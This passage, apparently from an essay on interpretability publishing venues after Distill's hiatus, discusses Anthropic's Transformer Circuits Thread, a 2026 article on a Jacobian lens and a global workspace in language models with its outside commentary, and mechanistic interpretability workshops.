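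| *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) | Hilton | Alignment Research Center's blog | Institute site |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) | Goh | ICLR 2025 | Conference |
| *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024) | Madsen | ICML 2024 | Conference |
| *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) | Madsen | Findings of ACL 2024 | Conference |
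| *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2022) | Madsen | ACM Computing Surveys | Journal |

Eight of the twelve works appeared mainly on an organisation's own website. Some also exist as preprints, including *Toy Models of Superposition* and the paper on evaluating sparse autoencoders, and Hilton's post also appeared on the Alignment Forum. None of the twelve appeared at a workshop or in one of Distill's successors, although Olah co-wrote a piece for VISxAI in 2021, just before the period covered here.

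Half of the twelve works come from one team at Anthropic, and neither Olah nor Carter is the first-named author of any of them. The twelve decisions were therefore not independent, and the table reflects what a few employers allow and pay for more than what six individuals prefer.

### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* opened in December 2021, five months after Distill's editors announced their break. Its team aims to reverse engineer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, into programs that people can understand. They wrote on the site that interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles and that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, the team followed David Ha's example and built their own website.

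The Thread took its name and inspiration from Distill's *Circuits* thread, which it lists among its own articles. Like *Circuits*, it uses interactive figures and builds up a subject through linked pieces of varying length. Its first items also included exercises, videos and PySvelte, a tool for connecting Python to interactive diagrams on a web page.

The site has been more productive than Distill was. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's feed, lists 54 items from December 2021 to July 2026, excluding a link to the original Distill series. But 19 of these are instalments of "Circuits Updates", a series of brief notes and early results. In the April 2024 instalment, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some were minor points that the team did not expect to become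 papers. Distill's editors put a lot of work into each article, so the journal was poorly suited to such notes.

The Thread does not replace Distill for authors outside Anthropic. It has no call for submissions, although the team mentioned that it might host collaborations with other institutions. It is also less neutral than the one-off project websites that Distill's editors recommended, because everything on it appears as Anthropic's research.

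### A 2026 article and its outside commentators

The Thread's feed for July 2026 includes an article by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding which words a model is ready to output at a given point in its processing, even if it never outputs them.

At each layer and token, a transformer stores its working state as a long list of numbers, h. A small change to h at layer ℓ alters the states at the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

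J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the token whose state changes and t′ is a token at which the effect appears. Averaging matters because a state may lead to a particular word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The average keeps the effects that hold across many contexts. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual output step, W_U:

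lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

This produces a ranked list of words. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The researchers concluded that models have a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, while much routine processing happens without them. They compare this to global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the human brain, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

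An interactive figure in the article covers a prompt to count to five and introspect deeply. Readers can hover over a grid of top-ranked words, arranged by layer and position, and pin a word to follow its rank. "Halfway" and "done" appear inside the model although neither is in the prompt or the answer. The figure is a version of the tool the team used in its research, so readers can look for patterns beyond those described in the text.

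Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache et al., 2026) contains comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

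Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the article's authors, in late May and early June. The article was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Two of their concerns show what this added:

- In people, information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, and the first draft did not establish this for the model. A later analysis found that early layers represent ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, whereas later layers quickly settle on one interpretation.
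- The workspace seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. Further analysis suggested that many of these belonged together, leaving about six coherent ideas in total.

These exchanges did much of what good peer review does, and readers can see who took part. Distill's discussion articles were a precedent, and the Thread's team cited them when it published outside comments with *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. However, Anthropic chose the commentators, and no outside editor could reject the article. Dehaene and Naccache might also be inclined to welcome a finding that extends their own theory. Nanda's replication is stronger evidence because it comes from a competing company and tests the method on another model.

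Self-publication also removes any limit on length. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* complains that Anthropic's article is too long for a commentator to address fully in good time, and that the difference between research and press releases is shrinking. The newsletter mainly objects to using the method as a measure of consciousness, which the researchers don't claim it is. Its complaint about length is harder to dismiss, because a journal would usually give reviewers time to finish before the public saw the results, whereas here most critics had to start after publication.

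None of the six sampled authors wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Seminar slides with the same title (Liang, 2026) list 16 authors for the article. The third is Adam Pearce, who launched Google's AI Explorables before moving to Anthropic. Anthropic has therefore hired some of the few people who specialise in this format, and pays them for work that Distill relied on volunteers to do.

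### Mechanistic interpretability workshops

Mechanistic interpretability also gained its own workshops at the major machine learning conferences. The first, at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024, accepted 93 papers (ICML, 2024), compared with eight clear interpretability posts in the ICLR track's 2025 and 2026 editions combined. The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul.

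There seem to be no public totals for submissions to any of the three workshops, or for papers accepted in 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how selective the workshops are or whether they have grown in anything but attendance.

In 2024 authors submitted papers of four or eight pages through OpenReview for double-blind review, using ICML's LaTeX template, so they could not submit a web page. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for four or nine pages. For 2026, ICML required a single PDF made with LaTeX for its main conference, and the workshop probably had a similar rule. Authors could still link to an interactive version, but they would have had to write a conventional paper as well.

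The workshops welcome explanation more openly than most conferences do. The 2024 call invited coding tutorials and "distillations of key and poorly explained concepts", and gave *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as an example of a distillation. That paper was one of the Thread's first articles, and the workshop could not have accepted it in its original form. The call also told reviewers to judge originality, novelty and technical strength, so a clear account of a known result might still have scored poorly. The organisers went further in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), welcoming replications, critiques and educational materials, and warning that they would reject papers that hid significant limitations.

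Workshop review can miss problems too. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* won the 2024 first prize of $1,000. The following year, the ICLR track post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* disputed the significance of the patterns in that paper.

The workshops are non-archival, so they do not compete with the Thread for the right to publish an article. In 2026 authors could present papers that the main conference had already accepted or that NeurIPS was still reviewing, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). The workshops offer discussion with other specialists, and Olah spoke remotely at one in 2024.

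### Speed, form and credit

Distill's editors, including Olah and Cammarata, wrote in 2021 that self-publication can move very fast and that their own reviews had become slow. Speed matters for the monthly updates, but it is a weaker reason to self-publish the major articles, because a preprint is just as quick and gives a paper a permanent address. The workshops are not especially slow either. Authors received decisions 25 days after the deadline in 2024, and the 2026 schedule allowed 35 days, though most years have at most one such deadline.

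Control over form is the reason with the best direct support. Anthropic's team said it wanted Distill for its interactive articles, which preprint servers such as arXiv did not offer. When the team chose its venue in December 2021, VISxAI was the only successor that already accepted interactive articles. The ICLR track's first call required authors to write about someone else's ICLR paper, and TMLR did not accept web pages until November 2025. By then the Thread had its own tools and readers, so the team plausibly saw little reason to move, but it does not seem to have explained why it stayed.

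This explanation fits the rest of the sample less well. Madsen's papers and Goh's work on sparse autoencoders went to PDF-based venues, so interactive figures cannot have been the deciding factor in where to publish them.

These authors may not have needed academic credit, but that is an inference, since none of them seems to have given it as a reason. Olah and Carter already had strong reputations and company jobs, and the field cited their team's self-published work anyway. The 2024 workshop call refers to at least five of the Thread's articles as part of the research literature. *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum, described the workshop as "a lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy, meaning that interpretability had earned much of its standing before it had its own workshop.

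Madsen's record is consistent with this. He was a doctoral student for much of the period and published in a journal and at conferences, where academic credit is clearest. But one student is weak evidence, and some company researchers also use formal venues. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who have both published on the Thread, co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which appeared in TMLR. Their co-authors came from universities and several other organisations, and some may have needed the publication more than Batson and Lindsey did.
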